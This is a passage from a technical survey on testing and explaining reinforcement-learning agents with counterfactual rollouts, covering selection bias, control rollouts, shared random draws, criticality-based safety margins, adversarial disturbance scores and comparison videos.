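Subtracting V(s) from both Q-values doesn't change the difference between them, so the difference in advantages, A(s,a) − A(s,a′), is the same. At the car's junction, the difference is −20 − (−26) = 6 in Q-values and 1.5 − (−4.5) = 6 in advantages.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, prove a more general version, which they use to train software-writing agents. If the alternative action is random, with probabilities q(a′|s), then:

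E[G − G′] = Q(s,a) − Σ q(a′|s) Q(s,a′)

This equals the ordinary advantage only if the alternative action is sampled from the agent's own policy and can be the same as the original. If the researcher samples from the policy but excludes the original action, the expected difference is A(s,a)/(1 − π(a|s)). For the car, that is again 1.5/0.25 = 6.

The distinction matters most for agents that strongly favor one action. If the car took the main road 99% of the time, V would be −20.06 and the main road's advantage only 0.06, because the average would consist almost entirely of main-road trips. The rollout difference would still be six minutes. Rollouts can therefore show how much worse an alternative is even when the usual action's advantage is close to zero.

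The formula holds only if the same policy completes both runs. F and colleagues collected their runs throughout training, so an early version of the agent may have produced the original run and a later, more skilful version may have produced the alternatives. The difference would then include the later agent's extra skill, which would usually favour the alternatives. This is unlikely to explain V-Goal's good results, but it could explain why some alternatives beat the Q-gap's run.

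Li and colleagues also require the researcher to fix the step in advance. If the researcher picks it after seeing the whole run, the average no longer has this simple meaning. Picking the run by its outcome causes a similar problem.

### Why a path can pass without being optimal

The link between single deviations and optimal behaviour comes from the policy improvement theorem, which *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, states for two deterministic policies π and π′:

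If Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s, then V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s.

If taking one action from the new policy π′ and then returning to the old policy π never lowers the expected return, then switching to π′ completely doesn't lower it either. The proof replaces π one step at a time. Taking the first action from π′ doesn't lower the expected return, and neither does taking the next action from π′ instead of returning to π. Repeating this indefinitely gives an agent that always follows π′.

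If a test fails because many rollouts show that Q(s,a′) is higher than V(s), the theorem implies that the developer can improve the policy by changing only the agent's choice in that state.

It also shows that, in a finite problem with accurate values, a policy is optimal if no action in any state has a higher Q-value than V(s). F and colleagues check only the states on one run. The following deterministic example shows how much that can leave out.

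At the start, the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the run. If it goes right, it reaches a second state, where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 10. The agent's policy is to go left at the start and to choose the action that gives 0 in the second state.

| Choice | Return if the agent then follows its policy | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|
| Start: left | 5 | 5 |
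| Start: right | 0 | 10 |
| Second state: the policy's action | 0 | 0 |
| Second state: the other action | 10 | 10 |

The original run goes left and earns 5. The test forces the agent to go right, where the policy then chooses the action with reward 0, so the alternative earns 5 less. The original run therefore passes the test, although the best path earns 10, and more rollouts would give the same result. The policy's mistake is in the second state, which the original run never reaches. In that state, the other action is worth 10 and V is 0.

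Real agents could easily have gaps like this. An agent that learns early that going right gives no reward will stop going right, so it gets no practice in the second state and never finds the reward of 10. The path it prefers then looks better than the alternatives partly because the agent handles the alternatives badly. This is still a good reason for that agent to stay on its path, but it doesn't show that the path is the best.

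Longer deviations can find such gaps. If the researcher forces the agent to go right and then take the other action in the second state, the alternative earns 10 and the original run fails the test. The researcher can also correct the policy in the second state first and then repeat the one-step test at the start, where going right will then earn 10.

The number of possible deviations makes this test difficult. LunarLander has four actions, and V-Goal's top five runs averaged 319 steps. Trying every single-action deviation takes 3 × 319 = 957 rollouts. Trying every five-action sequence that begins with a deviation takes 3 × 4⁴ = 768 rollouts per state, or about 245,000 in total. Holding one alternative action for several steps takes no more rollouts than a single-step deviation. This would miss the right answer in many games, but it makes sense for a spacecraft, where one step lasts a fiftieth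 of a second, so firing an engine for half a second takes 25 steps.

The LunarLander result also looks odd given such a short deviation. A good agent should recover easily from a fiftieth of a second of the wrong thrust, yet every alternative to V-Goal's run earned less than the original, possibly because the original run was unusually lucky.

### How choosing the best run biases the comparison

F and colleagues chose their run partly for its good outcome. Such an outcome usually depends on chance as well as the agent's skill, and only the skill carries over to a new rollout.

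To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that actions make no difference and every run's return is pure luck. A researcher collects 100 independent runs, picks the best one and compares it with 50 fresh runs from the start. Each of the 150 runs is equally likely to be the best (ignoring ties), so the chance that the best is among the first 100 is 100/150, or two in three. In that case, none of the fresh runs beats the original, and the researcher might conclude that the original actions were excellent.

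If a researcher picks the best of n runs and then tries m new ones, the original pick remains the best with probability n/(n + m).

| Number of runs to choose from | Chance that none of 50 fresh runs beats the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Surviving 50 comparisons would be strong evidence that something other than luck was involved if nobody had selected the run, but almost no evidence if it was the best of 1,000. F and colleagues pick the best outcome from only a few top-ranked runs, which suggests a small n. But they also preferred V-Goal because its top runs had good outcomes in these same two tasks, so the effective n is larger.

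The real test differs from this example because the rollouts branch off partway through the trajectory, so they keep any good luck from before the branch. Suppose traffic makes each half of the car's trip faster or slower, independently and with a standard deviation of two minutes, and the car's choices don't affect its travel time. If the variation is normally distributed, the fastest of 100 trips will beat the average by about seven minutes, about 3.5 from each half. A rollout that turns off halfway keeps the time gained in the first half but meets new traffic in the second, so on average it will take about 3.5 minutes longer than the original trip, even though the turn itself adds no time.

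The bias shrinks towards the end of the run, because little of the run's luck comes after a late branch. So if the Acrobot alternatives really were longer even at the last few branches, luck alone probably wouldn't explain it. If both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, there would be no luck after the branch, and a single rollout would give the exact difference between the two actions. But PPO agents normally sample actions from their policy's probabilities during training, and F and colleagues don't say whether they turned sampling off for the test.

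The Q-gap's run in LunarLander probably had the opposite problem. All of the Q-gap's top-ranked runs had timed out with middling scores, so any rollout that ended in a normal landing would score higher. F and colleagues call V-Goal's run the "single best" and the Q-gap's the "top" one, so it is unclear whether they chose both by outcome. Either way, chance alone tends to produce this pattern, with worse rollouts after a very good run and some better ones after a mediocre run. The actions may also have mattered, but these comparisons can't separate their effect from chance.

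### Control rollouts that keep the original action

The remedy is to give the original action a second chance too. From the same state, the researcher runs one set of rollouts that begin with the original action and another set that begin with the alternative, and the same policy completes both. The estimate is the difference between the averages:

mean return after a − mean return after a′

The return of the original run no longer enters the calculation. In the traffic example, the control rollouts would also take 3.5 minutes longer than the original trip, so the average difference would be zero, as it should be. Controls also solve the problem of runs from different stages of training, because the early agent's performance no longer affects the comparison.

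In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use such a control, which they call a paired placebo, to study language-model agents that do back-office work for a simulated online shop. When another model proposes a replacement for one of the agent's actions, they run five continuations with the replacement and five with the original action, then take the difference between the two success rates.

Their data show that a single recorded outcome can be unreliable. Before the experiment, they replayed the agent's own action five times from an early point in each run. They kept a recorded success only if at least four of the five continuations succeeded, and a recorded failure only if at most one did. Of the 78 failures, 62 passed this check, but only 41 of the 65 successes did. The failures were more likely to pass because Canale and Soulis had already restricted them to tasks that the agent failed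 repeatedly. Still, more than a third of the successes were not reliable. If a researcher had forced a different action in one of those runs and the agent had failed, it might well have failed with its original action too.

The same mistake can exaggerate the benefit of a new action. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) studied 30 failed runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Because all the original runs had failed, any success after changing an action would look like an improvement over the recorded outcomes. Zhang used a repeat of the original action at the same step as the control. Compared with this control, replacing actions at the steps where the agent was least confident raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6.

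Zhang also guards against another form of selection. Suppose a researcher tries four alternative actions, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs 16 rollouts of each. The highest observed success rate will average about 42%, because choosing the highest favors lucky results. Zhang therefore uses one set of rollouts to choose the alternative and a separate set, with new random seeds, to judge it. F and colleagues would need the same precaution if they tried every other action in a state and reported the most successful one.

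Controls work only if they go through the same procedure as the rollouts they are compared with. *ReplayRCA* restores each situation by repeating all the earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the original exactly. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents that answer questions about videos. One set of replays scrambles the visual evidence, while a "sham" set leaves it intact but uses the same prompts, frames and number of repeats. Any change that appears in both sets must come from the replaying itself.

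Sometimes the environment isn't repeatable enough to test. Li and colleagues ran the known correct solution to each software task three times and discarded tasks whose test results differed between runs. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another, often because the tests depended on details such as the order in which a program listed the items in a set.

### New random draws or the same ones

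A rollout can use new random events or repeat those of the original run. In the car example, using new events is like turning off the main road on another day with similar traffic, which shows what usually happens after a turn. Repeating the original events is like turning off on the day of the original trip, with the same lorries and the same sequence of traffic lights, which shows what would have happened that day.

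*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a corridor next to lava. An expert can feel the wind and moves forward only when it is favourable, pausing otherwise. Suppose the wind is favourable 70% of the time. Moving forward regardless of the wind would then be safe in 70% of rollouts with new wind. But moving forward was always safe when the expert moved and would always have ended in the lava when the expert paused. The weighted average of these two cases is again 70% (0.3 × 0% + 0.7 × 100%).

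In causal inference, a rollout counts as a counterfactual only if it replays the same hidden events; if the events are new, it is an intervention. By this standard, many "counterfactual rollouts" in the explanation literature are interventions, and F and colleagues don't specify which kind they ran. Huang, Bo and Zhang point out that recorded data alone usually can't show what would have happened under the same hidden events if the expert had acted differently, because the recordings cover only what followed the action the expert took. A simulator can show this if the researcher can restore its random events as well as its visible state.

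Restoring those events can also make the comparison far more precise. The variance of the difference between two returns is:

Var(G − G′) = Var(G) + Var(G′) − 2 Cov(G,G′)

When both rollouts include the same events, their returns tend to rise and fall together, and the last term removes much of the noise. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested this in a simulation where eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator saves the state of its random number generator, so the same random draws can be used with and without one agent's work. Over a single step, using independent draws made the variance 934 times larger. It also made the agent's contribution look harmful in 46.9% of samples, compared with none when the draws were shared. In that simulation, putting water on the fire or clearing fuel can't increase the burning.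 The average effect was the same with either method.

The advantage is smaller over longer periods. Once the fire has spread differently in the two versions, the same random number may be used for a burning tree in one and bare soil in the other. When Moghaddasi replayed actions to the end of the episode, even 256 repeats per action gave results too noisy to rank an agent's actions reliably. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) adds that sharing random draws can increase the noise if the two returns tend to move in opposite directions, and recommends measuring this first.

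The random events include the agent's own choices when its policy is random. In January 2026, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, showed how to hold these fixed for a language model. The model picks each word or part of a word by the Gumbel-max method. It adds a random number Uᵥ to the logarithm of each option's probability pᵥ and takes the option with the highest total:

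choice = argmaxᵥ (log pᵥ + Uᵥ)

If the Uᵥ come from a standard Gumbel distribution, each option wins with exactly its intended probability. The system records these numbers, so it can reuse them when the probabilities change.

The car could reuse its random numbers at the junction in the same way. Suppose they are 0.2 for the main road and 0.9 for the side streets. The car adds each number to the natural log of that route's probability and takes the route with the higher total. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the totals are −0.09 and −0.49, so it takes the main road. If news of a traffic jam changes both probabilities to 0.5, the totals become −0.49 and 0.21, and it takes the side streets. A smaller change to 0.7 and 0.3 would leave it on the main road. With new random numbers, the car might have switched routes by chance, and the researcher could have mistaken that for an effect of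 the news.

Farzaneh and colleagues study an agent that sets up a mobile-phone base station from written instructions. After seeing the result, the operator can ask what would have happened with a different instruction. The environment's randomness is harder to reuse than the model's because nobody records it. The researchers therefore train a neural network to infer likely values for it from what the base station did, then run a simplified simulator with those values.

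To check the method, they ran their detailed network emulator with the new instruction and the original random seed. The method's average error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the detailed emulator with new randomness. In 92 of 100 cases, a language model judge also found the method's written report closer to the true one. The method did better even though it used a cruder simulator, so for this question, knowing the random events mattered more than having an accurate model of the network. New draws are not meant to reproduce one particular occasion, so it would be unfair to judge them in general by this comparison. The test also involved only one decision per run, and errors in the inferred events could grow over a long trajectory.

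Using the same draws does not remove selection bias. Suppose the main road and the side streets both take 20 minutes on average, and a researcher picks the fastest of 100 trips on the main road, which took 15 minutes because every light was green. Replaying that day with a turn into the side streets would probably give a trip of about 20 minutes. The researcher could correctly say that the main road saved five minutes that day, but not that it is the better route. A passenger who asks about one trip may want to know the time saved that day, while a developer who wants to know whether the car chooses well needs the average over many days.

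### Designing a sound test

For LunarLander, a better test could begin with a specific question, such as why the craft fired its main engine at a given moment rather than coasting. Before running any rollouts, the researcher would use an importance score or a user's questions to choose perhaps ten states. The researcher would then make the craft coast for half a second from each.

The control needs to last as long as the deviation. In one set of rollouts, the craft repeats its recorded actions for half a second, and in the other it coasts for the same time. The final policy then takes over in both. With 50 rollouts of each kind at ten states, the test takes 1,000 rollouts, about as many as trying each single-action deviation once along the whole run. Whether 50 is enough depends on how much the returns vary.

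Suppose the craft averages 205 points after repeating its recorded actions and 180 after coasting, and the difference is much larger than chance variation would explain. The researcher can then tell the user that coasting at that moment lowers this agent's score by about 25 points on average. If both averages are close to 180 while the original run scored 207, the original run was probably lucky, and the choice to fire the engine doesn't explain its high score.

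Neither result would show that firing the engine was the best possible choice. To test that, the researcher would have to look for a better way to continue after coasting, for instance by letting a stronger agent or a planning algorithm take over from the original policy. If the stronger agent scores 230 after coasting, a better path was available that the original policy could not follow.

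## Measuring the cost of deviation with repeated rollouts

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated rollouts to measure how much average return an agent loses when it stops following its policy for a while. A stopping rule determines when there are enough rollouts. The paper then uses these measurements to calibrate quick scores such as the Q-gap, so that someone supervising a live agent can see roughly how many mistakes it can make without losing too much return.

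### True criticality

True criticality is the expected loss of return when the agent's next n actions are random:

c(t,n) = E[return under π] − E[return with random actions from step t to t + n − 1, then π]

Both returns start at step t. Each random action is drawn uniformly from the available actions, including the one the policy would have picked.

For n = 1, true criticality is V(s) minus the average Q-value. If the car always takes the main road at the junction, V is −20. The average Q-value is −23, the mean of −20 and −26, so the true criticality is 3 minutes. That is half the difference between the routes, because a random choice picks the main road half the time. The formula is close to the best-minus-mean score of Huang and colleagues, but it uses measured returns instead of the agent's estimates.

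Larger values of n reveal combined effects that one-step tests don't detect. Suppose the car's two chances to brake for a pedestrian come at consecutive steps, braking is one of five actions, and a collision carries a 100-point penalty. With n = 1, the car can still brake at the second chance, so the true criticality is zero. With n = 2, it misses both chances with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the true criticality is 64. This score applies to the two steps together and can't be divided between them.

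The foil here is random behaviour, so a high score doesn't explain why the car took the main road rather than the bridge. If n is large enough, a competent driver would score high on almost any road.

### The procedure and its horizon

Grushin and colleagues estimate true criticality in four steps:

1. Run the agent to step t and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the policy continue for h steps and record the discounted return.
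3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy complete the h steps, and record the return. Repeat this N times.
4. Subtract the average return in step 3 from the return in step 2.

Step 2 needs only one run if nothing is random. In a random environment, Grushin and colleagues recommend N runs for this step too. If the simulator is deterministic but can't restore a saved state, the researcher can replay the original actions from the start of the episode. The method fails if the environment is random and the simulator can't restore states.

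The two Atari games they used were deterministic, but one type of agent had noise in its network, so its Q-values could differ slightly each time it saw the same screen. They still ran step 2 only once, so any luck in that run would bias all N differences, and more trials wouldn't reveal it. Control rollouts avoid this bias.

The horizon h saves computing time. If the loss is spread evenly over time, stopping after h steps misses a share γʰ of it. For an error of 1% with a discount factor of 0.99:

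h = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 = 458.2, rounded up to 459 steps

Losses are often spread unevenly. If a wrong turn loses the car 100 points 500 steps later, the whole loss falls beyond the horizon. However, discounting would have reduced that loss to 0.66 points anyway, so it obscures delayed damage more than the horizon does. Grushin and colleagues considered leaving out discounting but thought it unfair to judge an agent by a total it hadn't learned to maximise. This is reasonable for judging the agent, but a person supervising a lorry cares about a crash whether it is 5 or 500 steps away.

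### How many rollouts are enough

After each trial, the researchers calculate the margin of error of the average difference:

margin = t × s/√N

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences so far, and t is about 2 for 95% confidence. They stop when the margin is 0.2 or less, after at least ten trials. With a standard deviation of 1, this takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96.04, or about 97 trials. (With the exact value of t for a sample of this size, it takes 99.) The number grows quickly with the standard deviation and with the precision required:

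| Standard deviation | Trials for a margin of 0.2 | Trials for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 97 |
| 1 | 97 | 385 |
| 2 | 385 | 1,537 |

These numbers are correct only if the return of the original policy is known exactly. If it varies as much as the return after random actions, each condition needs twice as many rollouts. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier LunarLander design, which has 50 rollouts of each kind. If returns have a standard deviation of 50 points, the margin of error is about 20 points, so a difference of 25 would be just large enough to detect.

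Stopping as soon as the margin of error looks small enough can make the results less reliable than they seem. Wu and Kawai (2025) explain in *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* that it is not feasible to determine the exact number of trials needed, so a stopping rule has to estimate it from the data. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) states that the confidence level has to take the stopping rule into account. Otherwise, a researcher who checks after every trial has many chances to stop when the spread happens to look small.

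The stopping rule performs worst when disasters are rare. Suppose a random action causes a crash in 10% of trials and each crash loses 3 points, so the true criticality is 0.3. The chance of seeing no crash in the first ten trials is 35%. The standard deviation is then zero, so the rule stops and gives an estimate of zero. This estimate is off by 0.3, although the error is supposed to exceed 0.2 only 5% of the time. With a minimum of 50 trials, the chance of seeing no crash would fall to 0.5%.

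### From a quick score to a safety margin

Even with the minimum of ten trials per estimate, the experiments needed about 27.5 million simulated steps for each agent. Collecting the data for four agents took around a week on one desktop computer. An agent in use can't repeat this at every step, so Grushin and colleagues look for a proxy score that is quick to compute and tends to rise with true criticality.

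They trained agents with two algorithms, each with a proxy that doesn't depend on n. APE-X learns Q-values, so its proxy is the Q-gap. A3C learns action probabilities, so its proxy is the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities. A difference of 5 means that the agent's most likely action is about 148 times as likely as its least likely one.

The calibration works as follows:

1. Play 1,000 games and select one step from each. In half the games the choice is random. In the other half, it is the step whose proxy value is farthest from those already selected, so that rare high values also appear in the data.
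2. Estimate the true criticality of each selected step for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
3. Smooth the data and find, for each proxy value and each n, the level that 95% of the true criticality values stay below.
4. Choose a limit ζ on the acceptable loss. The safety margin is the largest tested n for which this level stays within ζ, provided that it also does so for every smaller tested n.

Suppose that for the car's current proxy value, the 95% levels are 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.8 for four and 1.7 for eight. With a limit of 1, the safety margin is four actions. The real margin could be as high as seven, because the researchers didn't test five, six or seven.

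The random half of the sample can reveal steps that scored low even though they came just before a possible disaster. Earlier tests, including the fidelity test used for EDGE and StateMask, missed these steps because they altered only the ones that scored highest. They could reveal only high scores at steps where changing the action made little difference to the outcome.

The limit applies to the average loss, not the worst possible loss. An expected loss of 0.8 could mean that the agent always loses 0.8 points after four random actions, or that it loses 80 points one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Both cases give the same safety margin, but the second is much more worrying for a lorry.

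### Results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested one agent of each type in both Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game. The Pong agents were nearly perfect, averaging above 20 out of 21 points. The Beamrider agents averaged about 7,000 points, which the researchers describe as an intermediate level.

The proxies were only weakly related to true criticality. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action usually reduced the reward only slightly unless the proxy was above 5. Even at the highest proxy values, many states had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, the same type of agent seemed to underestimate the importance of states with proxy values between 4 and 8, even though it played well enough to almost never lose a point.

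The APE-X agent in Pong also behaved strangely after random actions, sometimes losing a second point after it had regained control. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. More deviation doesn't always lead to greater losses, so testing only a few values of n is risky.

To check the calibration, the researchers calculated the 95% levels from 800 of the data points, excluding the 5% with the highest proxy values, and tested them on the other 200. Across the 24 combinations of game, algorithm and n, between 93% and 100% of the held-out values were below the level. Six combinations were under 95%, by at most two percentage points, which is within chance for a sample of 200.

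This is good evidence that the levels are about right on average, but not that the proxy is useful. A researcher could ignore the proxy and use one level for all states, and about 95% of new values would still fall below it. The test also compares the levels with estimates of true criticality, so it would not reveal rare crashes that the ten-trial minimum had missed.

Grushin and colleagues point out that safety margins often fall as the proxy rises. This pattern results partly from their method, because before calculating the margins they adjust the 95% levels so that these never fall as the proxy rises.

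The most practical test covered the moments before the agent's ship was destroyed in 100 games of Beamrider. The table shows the average safety margins with a limit of 1.

| Agent | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| A3C | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

For A3C, the margin was well below average four steps before the ship was destroyed. For APE-X, it was close to average at that point and dropped only in the last two steps.

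Just before the ship's destruction, the proxy's value was in its top 5% in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. If the proxy were unrelated to danger, both figures would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's errors.

That is optimistic, because a warning one step ahead leaves a person a fraction of a second to react, and the ship may already be doomed. The researchers didn't test whether a different action would have saved it, and they leave a user study to future work. The 47% also doesn't depend on true criticality, because the states with the highest proxy values are the same ones with the lowest safety margins. The difference in log probabilities would have given the same warnings without a week of rollouts. The calibration adds an interpretation of the warning, as a number of random actions and an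 expected loss.

### When the agent itself is heading for disaster

True criticality compares random actions with what the agent would have done, so it can be low in the most dangerous states. Suppose the car is about to drive into a barrier, for a penalty of 100 points, and random steering would avoid the barrier one time in five. Following the policy returns −100 and acting randomly returns −80 on average, so the true criticality is −20. By this measure, the car's choices matter less here than on an empty road.

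Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the proxy usually stays high. An agent typically makes a fatal move because the same move worked in similar situations where the choice did matter. The agent's network can't distinguish the two cases, so it gives a high proxy value in both. The low safety margins just before the ship's destruction support this explanation.

The reply justifies the warnings but not the definition. In these states, the proxy is useful because it differs from true criticality. A more accurate proxy would predict that random actions do little harm, and would no longer warn about the agent's own mistakes. The researchers suggest finding a definition that avoids this confusion. Even with the current proxy, more than half of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's occurred without a proxy value in the top 5%.

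### The definitions they rejected

An alternative definition compares random actions with an optimal policy. In the barrier example, the optimal policy would brake, so the state would get a high score however badly the car drove. Grushin and colleagues rejected this definition as impractical because it requires an optimal or near-optimal policy.

They also considered the variance in return after random actions, and the loss from taking the worst action instead of the best. The first two states in this table are their examples, and the third reverses the first. Each state has 21 actions, and the agent picks one worth 100.

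| Values of the 21 actions | Loss from a random action | Variance | Loss from the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worth 100, twenty worth −100 | 190.5 | 1,814 | 200 |
| Evenly spaced from −100 to 100 | 100 | 3,667 | 200 |
| Twenty worth 100, one worth −100 | 9.5 | 1,814 | 200 |

Grushin and colleagues give the first loss as 200, but under their definition, the random choice can include the agent's own action, which makes the loss 190.5. Variance ranks the second state highest, although a random action causes a larger loss in the first. Variance also gives the first and third states the same score, as it did in the earlier example with three actions. The worst-action score is the same for all of these states.

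Variance can still be useful for training. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used the variance of Q-values to decide when a learning agent should stop exploring. In a maze divided by a cliff with one gap, the gap had the highest variance. When the agent usually took the action it rated best in the 10% of states with the highest variance, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450.

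*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) describes a car on an empty, straight road where a sharp turn would hit a wall. Most actions are harmless, so the variance across actions may be low. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. However, if an agent always picks the same action, the weighted variance would be zero in every state. True criticality for one action would also be low on this road, because a random action is unlikely to be the sharp turn.

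Grushin and colleagues object to the worst-action score because it relies on the agent to identify the worst action, and the agent may be wrong. In a shorter account, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Grushin, Woods and colleagues chose random actions because a policy may not detect its own failings. A researcher could use rollouts to find the worst action instead, but the number needed would grow quickly with n.

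The replacement action can also come from the agent's own policy. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. It defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action in that state varies. Among 294 states from 70 questions, the choice of action had almost no effect on the result in more than half, while about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4.

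Their proxy for importance is the entropy of the agent's actions. They treat high entropy as high importance, the opposite of the rule Huang and colleagues used. Entropy was significantly higher in critical states, but a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one only about 71% of the time. Part of this relationship follows from the definition of criticality. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, entropy and criticality are both zero there, even if any other action would be disastrous.

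### Small disturbances in imitation learning

A random action is a strange model of the errors a trained robot makes. A robot arm that stacks cubes won't suddenly swing sideways, but it may miss the right position by a millimetre. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore measure the harm that the worst small error could do. They study imitation learning, where a robot learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Their score, SCRIM, is:

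C(s) = max Q̄(s, a_E + δ) − Q̄(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, δ is a disturbance no larger than a fixed bound in any direction, and a higher Q̄ means that failure is more likely. Trying every possible disturbance is impossible, so Ciftci and colleagues train a network to find harmful ones:

1. They freeze the robot's policy and let a second network, the adversary, add a small disturbance to each action.
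2. The adversary gets a reward of −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it learns to cause failures. A critic learns Q̄ at the same time.
3. For each state in the expert's recordings, they compare the critic's value for the expert's action with its value for the disturbed action.

In three of the four simulated tasks, the bound was 0.005 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. In the fourth, where the robot had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, it was 0.2. The score in that task was highest just before the robot grasped the hammer, when it was lining up its gripper with the handle.

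Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the robots with more weight on the states that scored highest. The table shows success rates over 100 attempts.

| Weighting | Stack cubes | Turn a tap | Insert a peg | Hammer a nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states equal | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Variance of Q-values | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Best minus mean Q-value | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
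| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

The improvements in stacking and hammering are much larger than chance would explain, but the improvement with the tap is not. SCRIM didn't help with the peg because, according to Ciftci and colleagues, the original policy was already accurate in the critical states. On a real robot arm, success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. With only 25 attempts per policy, the 20-point rise in stacking could still be luck.

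Better training is indirect evidence that the scores identify the states where errors matter. A more direct test disturbed the robot at a small share of steps, either those with the highest SCRIM or random ones. The table shows the drop in success rate in percentage points.

| Task | Share of steps | Adversary, highest scores | Adversary, random steps | Random noise, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
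| Stack cubes | 5% | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Turn a tap | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Insert a peg | 30% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Hammer a nail | 10% | 20 | 1 | 3 |

The adversary did at least twice as much damage at the steps with the highest scores. Random noise of the same size did almost no damage, so a test based on small random errors would have rated these steps as safe. But when Ciftci and colleagues added random noise at every step of the stacking task, success fell from 72% to 24%. The number of disturbed steps therefore matters, as n does for true criticality.

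SCRIM depends heavily on how well the critic and adversary have learned. Halfway through training, attacks at the highest-scoring steps did no more damage than attacks at random steps in three of the four tasks (all but hammering).

The score also doesn't quite measure the effect of a single error. The critic learns while the adversary keeps attacking, so both values in the formula include the effect of later disturbances. If those would make the robot drop the cube anyway, an error now adds little to the chance of failure, and the score could be low even where that error alone would cause a drop. Comparing rollouts that have a single disturbance with undisturbed controls could check this.

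## What people learn from alternative trajectories

A researcher can use repeated rollouts to measure how much worse the agent does, on average, when it leaves its path. A passenger who asks why the car stayed on the main road may find it more useful to watch what would have happened on the side streets. Researchers have tested videos of alternative paths on people since 2021, with mixed results. In the most careful studies, the alternative paths worked best next to a chart of the agent's expected rewards, and it is unclear how much they taught people on their own.

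### Comparing two agents from the same state

The best-tested method, COViz, grew out of an algorithm for comparing two agents. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, introduced in *I Don't Think So*, works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the algorithm checks what the other agent, the disagreer, would do there.
2. If the two choose different actions, the disagreer takes its own action and continues alone for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten in a driving simulator).
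3. The algorithm goes back to the state where they disagreed, and the leader plays on until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. The algorithm ranks the disagreements and shows the top five as videos, with both agents on the screen at once.

The ranking could have used how strongly each agent prefers its own action. But two agents can each be sure that the other is wrong and still end up in the same place, for instance after overtaking a lorry on different sides. The algorithm therefore compares the states where the two paths end:

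importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the last states that the leader and the disagreer reach. V is the sum of both agents' values for a state, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Adding the two agents' values can hide a disagreement about goals. Suppose a fast driver rates its own final position 0.9 and a cautious driver's 0.4, while the cautious driver rates its own 0.9 and the fast driver's 0.4. Both positions total 1.3, so the disagreement scores zero. The score works best when both agents rate the same final position lower.

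People were better at identifying the stronger agent when they saw where agents disagreed than when they saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. The study had 74 participants and compared three Frogger agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. The advantage was significant for all three pairs. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs.

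A second study, with 45 people, used driving agents that differed in priorities rather than skill. Participants judged which agent showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS had a significant advantage in only one comparison, and the researchers attributed that advantage mainly to a HIGHLIGHTS summary that showed only the bottom lane.

### How COViz works

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, replaced the second agent with the first agent's own second choice. Their method, COViz, does the following in every state the agent visits:

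1. It finds the actions with the highest and second-highest Q-values.
2. It forces the second-best action, lets the policy take over again, and records the next seven states.
3. It restores the simulator to the original state, and the agent takes its preferred action.

After 200 games, COViz pairs each forced path with the actual path over the same seven steps. The video shows the actual car in green and marks the alternative car with a red rectangle. The two cars start in the same place and then separate.

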